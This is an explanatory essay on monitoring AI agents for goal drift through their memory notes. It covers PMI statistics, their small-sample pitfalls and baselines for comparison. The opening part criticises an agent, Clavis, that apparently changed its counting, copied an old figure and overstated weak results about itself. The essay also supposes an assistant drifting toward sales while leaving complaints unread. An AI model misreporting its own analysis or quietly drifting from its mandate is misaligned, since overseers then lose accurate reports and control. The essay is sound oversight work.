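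Ten more days of notes could have lowered the PMIs, but Clavis also seems to have changed how it counted. It reported 397 mentions of identity after 21 days and 342 after 31. A running total can't fall, so the agent must have altered its word list, its counting rules or the logs. Mentions of memory rose from 187 to 1,056 over the same period. The PMI of monetization and identity stayed the same to three decimal places, which would be quite a coincidence after these changes, so Clavis may have copied the old figure.

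The counts in the later report also don't fit together well. The PMIs and co-occurrences that constraints had with memory and with family imply that memory appears in only about three-quarters as many units as family, yet the report gives memory nearly four times as many mentions. Unless units that mention memory do so about five times as often, on average, as units that mention family do, the program that made the map and the one that counted mentions were probably searching for different words.

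Even if the figures are right, they don't support the agent's interpretation. Clavis called the link between constraints and family "near-deterministic" and wrote that it mentioned constraints every time it wrote about family. A base-2 PMI of 0.924 means the two topics appeared together 1.9 times as often as expected by chance. For constraints to appear in every paragraph about family, it would have to appear in about 53% of all paragraphs. If Clavis used natural logarithms, the figure would be about 40%. Either share seems unlikely, because constraints had the fewest mentions of the ten topics.

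Constraints may have looked like a hub partly because the topic was rare, since PMI tends to favour rare topics. Content and automation appeared together 139 times in the later report, nearly five times as often as constraints and family, but had a PMI of only 0.362. A map drawn from raw counts would have put the agent's everyday work at the centre. Both maps are valid, but they measure different things, and neither shows which topic matters most to the agent.

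Monetization's PMI of −0.462 with identity means that the two topics appeared together about 73% as often as chance would predict. An agent with no aversion to money could produce the same figure by writing about prices in one paragraph and about who it is in another. Monetization was also not unusual by the time of the later report, in which automation and identity had a similar PMI of −0.394.

### Consolidation depth and the self-reference effect

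Clavis then examined why some topics scored higher than others for depth. Topics with a place in a story averaged 0.97 and the rest averaged 0.38, and Clavis called this a controlled experiment. But having a place in a story is one of the features that raise the score, so some of the difference comes from how the score is calculated.

Topics with a specific date also averaged 0.97, compared with 0.38 for those without. The numbers match because the same two topics, family and identity, had both features. They were also the two that Clavis classed as being about itself, so it was making the same comparison each time.

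This comparison led to Clavis's boldest claim, that its memory showed a self-reference effect. In people, this is the tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. After 31 days, family scored 1.00 and identity 0.76, for an average of 0.88. Clavis gave the average of the other eight topics as 0.38. It reported an effect size of about 2.5, meaning the gap was about two and a half times the typical spread within the groups, and said this exceeded the 0.5 to 0.8 typical of people. Recalculating from the ten published scores gives about 2.4, which is close to the reported figure. But the effect sizes for Clavis and for people aren't comparable, because psychologists measure how much a person recalls, and Clavis measured how it had laid out a file.

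The reported significance is either wrong or refers to some other test. Clavis gives p < 0.01 from a permutation test, which regroups the data and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are only 45 ways to pick two topics out of ten. Family and identity had the two highest scores, so the real grouping gives the largest difference of all 45. The exact p-value is therefore 1/45, or about 0.022, which is the smallest this test can give. A figure below 0.01 could come from a programming error, too few random shuffles, or shuffling something other than topics.

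Clavis could have got a p-value below 0.01 by grouping its topics differently. It classed constraints as unrelated to the self, although it had named constraints the centre of its identity. If it had grouped constraints with family and identity, that group would have held the three highest scores. Only one of the 120 ways to pick three topics from ten gives that result, so p would have been 0.008. A result that can change this much when one topic moves between groups shouldn't carry much weight, whichever grouping is right.

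The long-term file contains a simpler explanation for the high score of family. Its section on family has "never forget" in the heading and records that on 28 March 2026 Mindon, the person who gave the agent its computer, said he hoped it would remember the family. Clavis wrote that nobody had programmed it to put family first. That may be true of its code, but Mindon had told it what he hoped for, and a faithful assistant would write that down prominently. In the shop example, the agent would record the owner's order to clear the winter stock in the same way.

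The claim that the agent's memory "forgot" memory has a similar problem. After 31 days, the long-term file mentioned memory nine times, as often as family. One of the memory entries Clavis quoted from it was Clavis's own finding that memory was the only topic it had forgotten.

### Changing the notes to change the scores

Clavis then edited its notes to see whether the measures would change. In *Consciousness as Constraint Adaptation*, it reports that the depth of the memory topic rose from 0.64 to 0.70 after it added a story and a date to that section. It took this as evidence that the structure of a memory affects how the agent will treat it later. But stories and dates count towards the score, so the edit alone could have raised it.

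The next attempt was better, because Clavis wrote down its predictions first. In *I Spent 21 Days Studying My Own Memory*, it described four changes. It would present monetization as a way to keep its computer alive, for instance, and automation as a response to its hardware limits. It expected results within five to ten days. The report published after 31 days makes a rough check possible:

| Prediction | Earlier figure | After 31 days |
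|---|---|---|
| Depth of monetization rises by 0.10 to 0.20 | Not stated | 0.05 |
| Depth of memory rises by 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Depth of research rises by 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| PMI of automation and identity rises | Apparently not negative | −0.394 |

On these figures, none of the four predictions came true. Monetization ended at 0.05, so it can't have gained 0.10, because the score does not go below zero. The earlier figure for automation and identity is inferred from Clavis's statement that monetization was the only topic with negative links. These results are shaky because there are signs that Clavis's counting changed, but they don't support the idea that new wording in the long-term file would carry over into what the agent later wrote.

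One of the changes, a new template for Clavis's daily log, could have shifted the PMIs by itself. The template required every entry to explain its connection to identity. If a topic appears in every counting unit, its PMI with every other topic is exactly zero, because n_x equals N and n_xy equals n_y. A template that put identity into every paragraph would therefore have erased the "repulsion" of monetization, even if the agent still treated money as before.

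Clavis raised this worry itself, asking whether it was changing how it worked or "just moving words around". Mike Dolan, a reader who had built a memory system for another agent, replied that Clavis couldn't tell without a complete record of its conversations, because it was measuring a file that it also pruned. The daily log partly addresses this objection, as it holds 23 times as many words as the long-term file. But Clavis writes the log too, and the new template changed what went into it.

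### Clavis's own caveats

In *The Ironic Forgetting*, Clavis acknowledged that it had studied one agent for 21 days, that depth was only a proxy, and that studying its own memory was circular. It also suggested that its apparent preferences might come from training on human writing, in which relationships matter a great deal. It later said that it could not fully refute this, but cited the rise in memory's depth from 0.64 to 0.70 as evidence against it. That rise is too weak to support the argument. In *What I Found When I Analyzed My Own Memory*, Clavis added that it was not claiming that it was conscious or that 21 days of data were statistically significant.

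With those caveats, the PMI map is a fair description of which topics Clavis tended to put in the same paragraph, but it was never a test for drift. The drop from 0.924 to 0.619 between constraints and family is the kind of change someone monitoring for drift would look for, but there is no way to tell whether it reflects a change in the agent, ten days of different work or a new word list. Clavis says its logs and programs are public, so someone could recount both periods with the same words and the same unit, and shuffle the paragraphs to see how much the figures vary by chance.

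That would still leave out the agent's behaviour. Clavis cited its decision to write about consciousness when it could have been earning money, but it chose this example itself, as evidence of its values. Monetization appears in its logs on 20 of the 31 days. Clavis may have worked on making money most days or kept putting it off, and the PMI of −0.462 is consistent with either. A record of what it built, published and sold would help show which happened.

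## Why PMI misleads in small samples

Whether a change in PMI can be detected depends mainly on how often the two words appear together, which may be only once or twice in an agent's notes.

Suppose the shop assistant has written 400 paragraphs, about four months of notes at its usual rate. "Courier" and "helmet" each appear in 20 of them, and the two words are unrelated, so the expected number of paragraphs containing both is one. With these counts, the PMI is log2(n_xy), where n_xy is the number of paragraphs that contain both words.

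| Paragraphs with both words | PMI | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minus infinity | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 2 or higher | 2% |

The chances come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. Three or more shared paragraphs turn up about 8% of the time, and the PMI then corresponds to the words appearing together at least three times as often as expected by chance. Tracking ten topics, as Clavis did, gives 45 pairs. If all of them were as rare and as unrelated as "courier" and "helmet", three or four would still look strongly linked.

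### Pairs that never appear together

A PMI of minus infinity is awkward to average or plot, so programs often leave such pairs out. That discards the results in which chance kept the words apart. In the example, the average PMI of the remaining results is about +0.5 bits (the unit of PMI when the logarithm is base 2), although the true value is 0. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, warned that small counts lead to overestimates of this kind.

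Scoring the missing pairs as 0 instead lowers the average to about +0.3 bits but creates an inconsistency. A pair that never appears together then scores higher than one that appears together slightly less often than expected, as Jungmaier, Kassner and Roth (2020) point out in *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings*.

At moderate counts there is a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because a logarithm falls faster than it rises. If chance predicts ten shared paragraphs, finding twelve raises the PMI by 0.26 bits, while finding eight lowers it by 0.32. The two biases combine as follows when a program drops the zeros:

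| Shared paragraphs expected | Average error in PMI (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.51 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.15 |
| 10 | −0.08 |
| 20 | −0.04 |

These errors matter for detecting drift because they depend on how much the agent writes. Suppose a pair's true association stays the same, but the pair is expected to share five paragraphs in a busy month and one in a quiet month. Among months in which the pair appears together at least once, its PMI will average about two-thirds of a bit higher in the quiet ones.

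### The random error in a PMI

Even without bias, a single PMI can be far from the truth. Statisticians estimate its random error with the delta method, which replaces a curve with a straight line over short distances. It is easiest to follow in natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits:

1. PMI is ln(n_xy) + ln(N) − ln(n_x) − ln(n_y).
2. If a count n changes by a small amount d, its logarithm changes by about d/n.
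3. A Poisson count of n typically varies by about √n, so its logarithm varies by about √n/n, or 1/√n.

The counts of the single words vary too, and they tend to rise and fall with the joint count. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, works out the full variance:

Var(PMI) ≈ 1/n_xy − 1/n_x − 1/n_y + 2n_xy/(n_x × n_y) − 1/N

The terms after the first add up to a negative number, because n_xy can't be larger than n_x or n_y. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is therefore at most 1/√n_xy nats, or 1.44/√n_xy bits.

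If two words appear together in 29 paragraphs, roughly as often as "constraints" and "family" did in Clavis's later report, the standard error of their PMI is at most 0.27 bits, which makes the usual 95% margin at most about 0.53 bits either way. A PMI of 0.62 could then reflect a true value anywhere from 0.09 to 1.14. If the words share only one paragraph, the formula gives a standard error of up to 1.44 bits, but its linear approximation no longer works, because one paragraph fewer would make the PMI minus infinity.

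Fan tested the theory on simulated text with a vocabulary of 100 words, using each five-word window as a counting unit. For words that appeared in at least 5% of windows, the bias fell below 0.1 nats by 10,000 windows and below 0.02 by 50,000. For words in about 1% of windows, it was still between 0.05 and 0.17 nats at 50,000. Two unrelated words that rare should share about five of the 50,000 windows, so the predicted bias, based on the table above, is about 0.1 nats.

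The random error shrank with the square root of the amount of text, as expected, so halving it takes four times as many notes. But the simulated errors were only 0.85 to 0.9 times the predicted size for unrelated words, and 0.68 to 0.83 times for words with a positive association. Fan attributes this to the approximation, but a mistake in the formula is a more likely cause. The formula used for the simulation adds the two single-word terms that the derivation subtracts, and leaves out another term. For words that appear in 5% to 10% of windows, these differences alone would produce ratios of 0.83 to 0.91 for unrelated pairs and 0.69 to 0.83 for pairs that appear together twice as often as chance predicts.

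So the delta method probably works well for common words. But Fan left rare words out of this check because their joint counts were too small, and most word pairs in a few hundred paragraphs of notes have joint counts that small.

### Picking the luckiest pairs

Anyone exploring an agent's notes will probably sort the word pairs by PMI and look at the top of the list, where the pairs whose scores are most inflated by chance appear. If pairs vary independently, there is about a 58% chance that at least one of 45 unrelated pairs like "courier" and "helmet" appears together in four or more paragraphs and so has a PMI of 2 or higher.

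In the next 400 paragraphs, that pair is again expected to share one paragraph by chance, and there is a 74% chance that it will share one or none. Its PMI will then have dropped from 2 to 0 or lower, although nothing about the agent has changed. An owner who picks the strongest links in spring and checks them again in summer should expect many to weaken.

When many pairs are tested, a small p-value alone doesn't show that a pair is related, because some pairs will co-occur by chance. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, used 500,000 English sentences from the Canadian parliament and their French counterparts. If an English word and a French word each occur only once, the chance that they land in the same sentence pair is one in 500,000, or p = 0.000002. But there were 391 million such word pairs, so chance alone should have produced about 782 matches.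 Moore found 19,312, which means that about 4% of them were probably accidents. If there had been only 800 matches, nearly all of them would probably have been accidents, even though each would have had the same p-value.

### Copied wording

All of these calculations treat paragraphs as independent, but an agent's paragraphs often aren't. Suppose "courier" and "helmet" appear together in one paragraph, about a late parcel, and the assistant copies that paragraph into the next two days' notes as a reminder. Three paragraphs out of 402 now contain both words, and the PMI rises from 0 to 1.3, even though all three describe the same late parcel.

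Copying also makes the margin of error look too small. If the 29 paragraphs that contain the pair describe only ten events, each written up about three times, they provide about as much evidence as ten separate paragraphs, and the margin is closer to 0.9 bits than to 0.5.

Fan acknowledges that natural text violates the assumption of independence. The problem also affects single words. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* reports that a model ignoring the structure of language makes many words look unexpectedly frequent.

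### Minimum counts

Researchers have developed several corrections for these errors, mostly using large collections such as Wikipedia rather than agents' notes. The simplest is to ignore any pair that appears together fewer than, say, five times. Two unrelated words like "courier" and "helmet" have only about one chance in 270 of reaching that minimum, so the rule nearly always removes the three or four false links among 45 pairs.

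The minimum count also removes most real links. If "courier" and "helmet" appeared together twice as often as chance predicts, they would share two paragraphs on average and fall below the minimum 95% of the time. In Moore's parliamentary text, 88% of the word pairs that appeared together more often than expected appeared together five times or fewer.

The rule also makes selection worse, because any pair that passes in this example has a PMI of at least 2.3. If a link weakened so much that the pair dropped off the list, the rule would hide the change a monitor is looking for. A safer minimum would apply to the expected count, n_x × n_y / N, which doesn't depend on how often the words appeared together. "Courier" and "helmet" would then fail in every period, whatever their joint count.

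### Smoothing and discounts

Additive smoothing, also known as Dirichlet smoothing, adds a small number λ to every joint count, as if each pair had already appeared together λ times. Jungmaier and colleagues raise the totals for single words to match. If the tracked words are all about equally common, the smoothed PMI is

log2((n_xy + λ) / (E + λ))

where E is the expected joint count. With λ = 1, three shared paragraphs give 1 bit instead of 1.58, and none gives −1 instead of minus infinity. The average over all possible counts is −0.17 bits, much closer to the true value of 0 than +0.5 is.

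The adjustment also shrinks real links, and shrinks them more when there is less text. If two words appear together in two paragraphs when one is expected by chance, the pair scores 0.58. With four times as much text and the same association, they would appear together in eight paragraphs when four are expected, and the pair would score 0.85. An assistant that began to write more would therefore seem to connect the two words more strongly.

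There is also no obvious way to choose λ for an agent. Jungmaier and colleagues chose it by checking how well the word similarities they calculated matched people's ratings, but nobody has rated the words in the shop assistant's notes. A good choice improved the match by 10% to 16%, while a λ of about 0.3 on two million words of Wikipedia made it around 27% worse. They suggest a smaller value when in doubt.

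Context distribution smoothing, which they also describe, raises the count of one word in each pair to a power below 1, such as 0.75, before calculating its probability. This makes rare words seem more common, which lowers their PMI. Suppose five of ten tracked words appear in 20 paragraphs each and the other five in 180 each. Smoothing raises each rare word's share from 2% to 3.2% and lowers its PMI with any other word by 0.69 bits. A pair that shares three paragraphs then scores 0.89, and a pair that shares one scores −0.69.

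This keeps rare words from filling the top of a list. It does little for a monitor that follows one pair over time, because it subtracts the same 0.69 bits in both periods if the words stay equally common. It also doesn't reduce the random error, and a pair that never co-occurs still has a PMI of minus infinity.

The Pantel and Lin discount accounts for the joint count, n_xy, by multiplying the PMI by n_xy/(n_xy + 1) and m/(m + 1), where m is the count of the rarer word. With three shared paragraphs and a count of 20 for the rarer word, these fractions are 3/4 and 20/21, which reduce the PMI from 1.58 to 1.13. The discount also pulls negative values towards zero, so it would weaken the signal that the agent had begun to keep two topics apart. It is a rule of thumb and has no margin of error attached.

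### Testing whether a link is real

Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, builds a significance test into the score by making the expected count larger:

log2(n_xy / (E + √n_x × √(−ln(δ)/2)))

Here δ is an upper limit on the probability of getting such a count by chance. With δ = 0.05, the expected count for "courier" and "helmet" rises from 1 to 6.5, so the pair must share at least seven paragraphs to score above zero. This is far stricter than a 5% limit, since unrelated words would share seven or more paragraphs less than 0.01% of the time. The added term also uses the count of only one of the two words, so the score can change when the words swap places.

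On a Wikipedia collection of 1.24 billion words, a version of PMI that counted documents matched people's word associations better than ordinary PMI did. On the four largest sets of associations, its correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for ordinary PMI. Damani tuned the parameter δ on part of each set, which an agent's owner could not do with a few hundred paragraphs and no known associations to tune against.

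Dunning's log-likelihood ratio, G², measures how much better the counts fit two rates for "courier", one in paragraphs about helmets and one elsewhere, than a single rate throughout. Values above 3.84 should arise by chance about 5% of the time. Three shared paragraphs give 3.04 and four give 6.12, so a pair would need at least four to count as a link. Among 45 unrelated pairs, this threshold would still produce roughly one false link.

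Dunning preferred this test because the usual bell-curve approximation fails for rare words. When 0.1 occurrences are expected in 100 words, the true chance of at least one is 9.5%, but the bell curve gives 0.2%. In the helmet example, the bell curve would put the chance of three or more shared paragraphs at about 2% rather than 8%.

G² measures the strength of the evidence for a link, not the strength of the link itself. Moore notes that it grows in proportion to the amount of text. Three shared paragraphs in 400 give a G² of 3.04, while twelve in 1,600 give 12.2, even though the PMI is the same. A monitor that tracked G² in a growing memory store would therefore report that a link was strengthening when it was not. It makes sense to use G² to decide whether a link exists and PMI to describe its size.

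For counts this small, Moore recommends Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from every way the two words could be distributed across the paragraphs. At one of the cut-offs tested, G² estimated only about an eighth as many chance matches as Fisher's test did. Fisher's test took 16% longer on half a million sentence pairs, but the difference would be too small to notice on 400 paragraphs. For three shared paragraphs, Fisher's test gives p = 0.07.

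Here are the scores for "courier" and "helmet" under the methods that respond to the joint count:

| Shared paragraphs | PMI | Additive smoothing, λ = 1 | Pantel and Lin discount | Significance-adjusted PMI, δ = 0.05 | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minus infinity | −1.00 | Undefined | Minus infinity | 2.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −1.69 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.13 | −1.11 | 3.04 |
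| 4 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.52 | −0.69 | 6.12 |

### Comparing two periods with a prior

For a monitor checking whether a link has changed, log-odds with an informative prior is more suitable than PMI. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) presents methods of this kind for finding words that distinguish groups of speakers in the US Senate. The prior acts as imaginary text with typical word frequencies, which the program adds to both sides before comparing them. The program then divides the difference by its standard error. According to *Distinguishing words*, a guide to the topica software, this keeps rare words from dominating, as they do with raw log-odds.

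The method compares single words, but it also works for pairs if we look only at the paragraphs that mention helmets. Suppose there are 20 of these in each of two periods, and "courier" appears in three of them in the first period and one in the second. The PMI falls by 1.58 bits. "Courier" appears in 5% of all paragraphs, so a prior worth 20 paragraphs adds one with the word and 19 without it to each period. The odds become 4 to 36 and 2 to 38. The log odds now fall by 1.08 bits, or about 0.9 standard errors, well below the 1.96 usually required for significance.

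The weight of the prior is a matter of judgement. With 200 imaginary paragraphs instead of 20, the difference would shrink to a quarter of a bit, and a real change based on counts this small would shrink just as much.

### Resampling and shuffling the notes

None of these corrections deals with copied wording, but bootstrapping whole notes partly does. The program draws daily notes at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original collection, then recalculates the PMI. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times shows how much the PMI varies.

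Suppose the 400 paragraphs come from 80 daily notes, and we resample whole notes. If the three paragraphs containing both words are all from one note, about 37% of the resampled collections will include none of them. If they are from three different notes, only about 5% will include none. Resampling individual paragraphs would give about 5% in both cases, so it would not reveal when all the evidence for the link comes from a single day.

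Bootstrapping can't help with a pair that never appeared together, because the joint count will be zero in every resample. It also treats days as independent, which they aren't if the agent copies a reminder from one day to the next. An owner could resample whole weeks instead, but would have few to draw from. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) describes a related way to compare word frequencies in two collections without assuming anything about how words are arranged within or across documents.

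Shuffling the text helps correct the bias toward rare words. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) studied a score that amounts to a word's average PMI with the words near it. In a collection of 17 million words, rare words had high scores even after the researchers shuffled all the words. When they subtracted each word's average score across ten shuffled versions from its original score, the measure's success at telling proper nouns from verbs rose from 0.65 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

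In the helmet example, shuffling would show that dropping zeros raises the average score to about +0.5 bits. Subtracting that average would lower the score for three shared paragraphs to about 1.1. The correction makes the scores right on average but leaves each one as uncertain as before.

### How much text a one-bit change requires

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, approximate the standard error of the difference between two PMIs as √(1/n1 + 1/n2) nats, where n1 and n2 are the joint counts. They used it to test whether occupations such as nursing appear more often near female words or male words in the same text. The approximation slightly overestimates the standard error when comparing one pair across two periods, because it leaves out the small negative terms in Fan's formula.

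The counts below are for a one-bit fall in PMI, in which the joint count halves while each word stays as common as before. The last column is for words as rare as "courier" and "helmet", which appear together in two of every 400 paragraphs at first and one of every 400 later. The test for 45 pairs divides the usual 5% risk of a false result among them.

| Pairs tested | Chance of detecting the change | Joint counts needed | Paragraphs per period |
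|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 50% | 24 and 12 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 80% | 50 and 25 | 10,000 |
| 45 | About 50% | 68 and 34 | 13,600 |
| 45 | 80% | 106 and 53 | 21,200 |

At 100 paragraphs a month, the shop assistant would need four years to write enough text for each period, even in the easiest case. Fan's full formula reduces these figures by only about an eighth, and copied wording would increase them.

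Changes in PMI are easier to detect for common pairs. In the earlier example, "refund" and "urgent" appeared together in eight of 100 paragraphs. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a one-bit fall would take about 625 paragraphs, or six months, per period. The pair actually fell by two bits, from eight shared paragraphs to two, and one month of data on each side was nearly enough to establish the change. When the 20 refund paragraphs in each month are compared, G² gives p = 0.02 and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.065.

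Valentini and colleagues recommend longer word lists when counts are low. The owner could count "refund", "return" and "money back" as one topic, and "urgent", "today" and "at once" as another. This would raise the joint counts without the owner having to wait for more notes, but it could hide a change in just one of the words.

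## Choosing what to compare against

A large enough collection of notes can show that an agent's writing has changed, but not why. Premise 4 requires an observer to tell drift apart from changes with harmless causes, and that depends mostly on the baseline. There are seven obvious candidates:

| Baseline | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Statistical independence | Do two words occur together more often than unrelated words would? |
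| The same notes, shuffled | Is the difference between two periods larger than random variation would produce? |
| The agent's first weeks | How far has the agent moved since it started? |
| A rolling window, such as the previous four weeks | Has anything changed recently? |
| Sibling agents (copies with the same instructions and work) | Has this agent changed in a way that the others haven't? |
| The written mandate | Do the notes fit what the owner asked for? |
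| Past periods with similar tasks | Does the agent now treat the same kind of work differently? |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were statistically independent. It describes a single period, so if "refund" and "urgent" have a PMI of 2 in March, measuring change also requires their PMI for another month.

### The first weeks or the last few

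Suppose 60% of the shop assistant's paragraphs are about service, and this share starts to fall by one point a week. Comparing each week with the average of the previous four weeks will show a gap of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 points, which will never grow. Comparing each week with the starting level will show a gap of 20 points after 20 weeks.

The assistant writes about 25 paragraphs a week, so its weekly share has a standard error of about 10 points, and a gap of 2.5 points is too small to notice. With the fixed baseline, the average for weeks 17 to 20 is 18.5 points below the average for the four weeks before the decline began, which is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference between the two averages.

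A rolling window works better for sudden changes, because it shows roughly when they happened. If the share drops by 20 points in one week and stays there, the gap is 20 points in the first week, then 15, 10, 5 and 0. But from the fifth week on, the program detects nothing unusual, even though the assistant is still neglecting service.

Fixed baselines tend to trigger an alarm whenever a new project starts. If the shop starts renting out bicycles and rentals take up 30% of the notes, the share of service falls from 60% to 42%, and that of sales from 40% to 28%. The program will report an 18-point fall in service for as long as the rentals continue. Comparing the ratio of service to sales, which is still 3 to 2, would avoid this false alarm, but it wouldn't help with a project that consisted mainly of selling.

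After enough false alarms, the owner may set a new baseline, which is risky if drift has already begun. The long-term file in the earlier example went from 40 service entries out of 50 in March to 15 in April. If that was drift, a monitor first switched on in May would treat 15 as normal. It would miss the drift and raise an alarm if the assistant went back to putting service first.

An agent's first weeks may also be unusual. Cloos and colleagues describe one agent that spent much of its first 13 hours on the island climbing, inventing sports and testing how thrown blocks fly. From the fifteenth hour on, it mostly laid out patterns on the ground. Its behavior changed a lot even though it had no assigned goal to drift from. An AI shop assistant might similarly spend its first two weeks learning the returns policy. It makes sense to wait until the agent has settled in, then read a sample of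 the notes before adopting them as a baseline.

### Growing files and changing software

Memory stores tend to grow roughly linearly, with few deletions, as the island agents' files did. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a conversational agent that never deleted anything and accumulated 675 entries, but retrieved only five at a time. Statistics over such a store mostly describe entries that the agent isn't reading.

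As the file grows, it also hides new behaviour. If a file holds 20 weeks of notes with 60% on service, and the agent then writes nothing about service for four weeks, service's share of the whole file only falls to 50%, while its share of the new notes is zero. The monitor should count what the agent added in each period rather than everything in the file.

The software that writes the notes can change too. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work by one coding agent, which built up 389 curated memory files. At first, its memory consisted of an index, running ledgers and other documents kept by convention. In May, Helwig added a searchable store that also included transcripts and the project's version history. Comparing that store in August with the notes from March would have shown a large difference that had nothing to do with the agent's goals.

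Review policies matter as well. Helwig's software collected 154 possible decisions and 186 possible dead ends from the agent's sessions, but only 59 decisions and 47 dead ends passed review. The agent usually did the review itself, in batches that Helwig checked. A stricter or more lenient reviewer would have left a different record of the same work. These figures come from one project, and Helwig measured the reliability of the memory software, not drift.

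### Summaries and new models

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, provide the best figures on how much summarising can change a memory store. Their benchmark, AgingBench, simulates 50 sessions between a user and an assistant. In the first eight, the user mentions facts such as a library membership number or a favourite brand of cosmetics. These facts never change, so any that disappear from memory do so because of how the system keeps its notes. The table gives the share missing at the end:

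| How the system keeps notes | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the raw conversation and searches it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Edits a notebook after each session | 76% | 9% | 1% |
| Rewrites one summary after each session | 88% | 56% | 60% |
| Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 88% | 97% | 88% |

Facts can disappear for trivial reasons. In one run, the summary grew from 340 words to 1,943, and the line about the user's favourite brand moved from 40% of the way through to 93%. When the summary then went over its word limit, the software cut the excess from the end, including that line. If the shop assistant's summary put service last, the same process would remove service and leave sales. In another run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five.

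AgingBench also tested the effect of changing the model that writes the memory. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model but kept the stored notes, then compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, the notes lost 18 percentage points more of their early facts than in the comparison run. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o mini, the notes kept 21 points more.

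A newer model doesn't always keep more facts, though. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the system that summarises everything but the latest session, the share of facts lost rose by 64 points. Raw stores hardly changed. Results also varied widely between simulated users, with standard deviations of 25 to 30 points for the two GPT notebooks, so an owner can't correct for a new model by subtracting an average effect.

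Zhu and colleagues measured lost facts, not goals or word statistics, but losses this large would affect almost any count of what a file contains. As a precaution, the owner can record the date of every model change and take a new baseline afterwards. The owner could also use the paired design, having the old and new models write notes on the same week of messages. Any difference between the two sets would come from the models or from chance. The old baseline is still worth keeping, because changing the model can also change the agent's priorities.

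Counts from the daily log are safer to use than counts from the long-term file, because OpenClaw only adds to the log. A new model may still word the log's entries differently.

### The written mandate

The mandate is the most direct record of what the owner wants, but it is hard to compare against word counts from the notes. "Customer service comes before sales" ranks two priorities, and an assistant could follow it perfectly while writing 90% of its notes about sales in a week with few complaints. A program can check whether a subject in the mandate has disappeared from the notes, or whether a subject the mandate never mentions now dominates them, but neither result proves drift.

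Mandates also change often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files for coding agents from 1,925 software projects. Depending on the tool, developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files more than once, typically one to three days apart. A typical change to a file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added 57 words, while the median file had 485. Reviewers found that 92 of the 100 changes they checked, all made after a file's first version, altered the substance of the instructions.

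A monitor that compared June's notes with March's instructions could therefore report drift when the agent was only following newer instructions. So the owner's protected copy of the mandate needs to include every version, with its date. Software projects may change their instructions more often than shops do, but keeping dated versions takes little effort in either case.

Many of these files contain little to compare against. Of the 332 files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues classified in detail, only 24% had instructions about the agent's behaviour and role or about connecting it to other AI tools, and only 15% covered security. Most described how to test, build and organise the code. An agent that starts writing a lot about security may be pursuing a new goal or doing its job well in an area that nobody wrote instructions for.

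### Sibling agents

If a bicycle chain runs the same assistant in six shops, spring should affect all six. Suppose service falls by 20 points in the assistant's notes at one shop and by an average of 15 at the other five. Then 15 points of the fall are probably seasonal, and only the remaining 5 need another explanation. Comparing changes is better than comparing levels, because one shop may always have had more complaints.

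A comparison with only five siblings is weak evidence by itself. If none of the six agents has drifted, each has a one in six chance of showing the largest fall. With 19 siblings, that chance drops to 5%.

Agents that start out identical can also come to differ without drifting. Thirteen agents started from the same files on Cloos and colleagues' island, but only seven recorded that jumping before a throw sends a block higher, and their activities varied widely. This probably overstates the problem for shop assistants, whose assigned work keeps them similar. Comparing siblings can't reveal a change that affects all of them at once, such as a model update that makes every assistant favour sales.

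### Matching by task

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) presents a statistical method for comparing two periods only where their circumstances are alike. In the shop, the circumstance would be the kind of message that came in. Suppose the assistant mentions refunds in 80% of its notes on complaints and 20% of its notes on price questions. In March, 70% of messages are complaints, and in April only 30% are:

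March: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

April: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

Refunds have fallen by 24 points overall, but they have not fallen within either kind of message. A matched comparison correctly shows that the assistant is working as before.

The method averages the differences using the present period's mix of circumstances. If the share of complaint notes that mention refunds fell 20 points to 60%, the average change would be 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, because complaints make up only 30% of April's messages. With March's mix, in which complaints made up 70%, it would be 14 points. An owner who cares most about complaints should look at them separately, so that a month with few complaints doesn't make the change look small.

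To judge whether a difference is due to chance, the method randomly reassigns items between the periods, taking their circumstances into account. A simple version for the shop would shuffle the March and April labels among the complaints, then separately among the price questions.

The owner should match the two periods by what arrived in the inbox, which the assistant doesn't control, rather than by what the assistant worked on. An assistant that drifts towards sales may spend its day on sales messages and leave complaints unread. If the owner sorts the notes by what the assistant worked on, both periods may look the same within each kind of work, and the matching will have hidden the drift.

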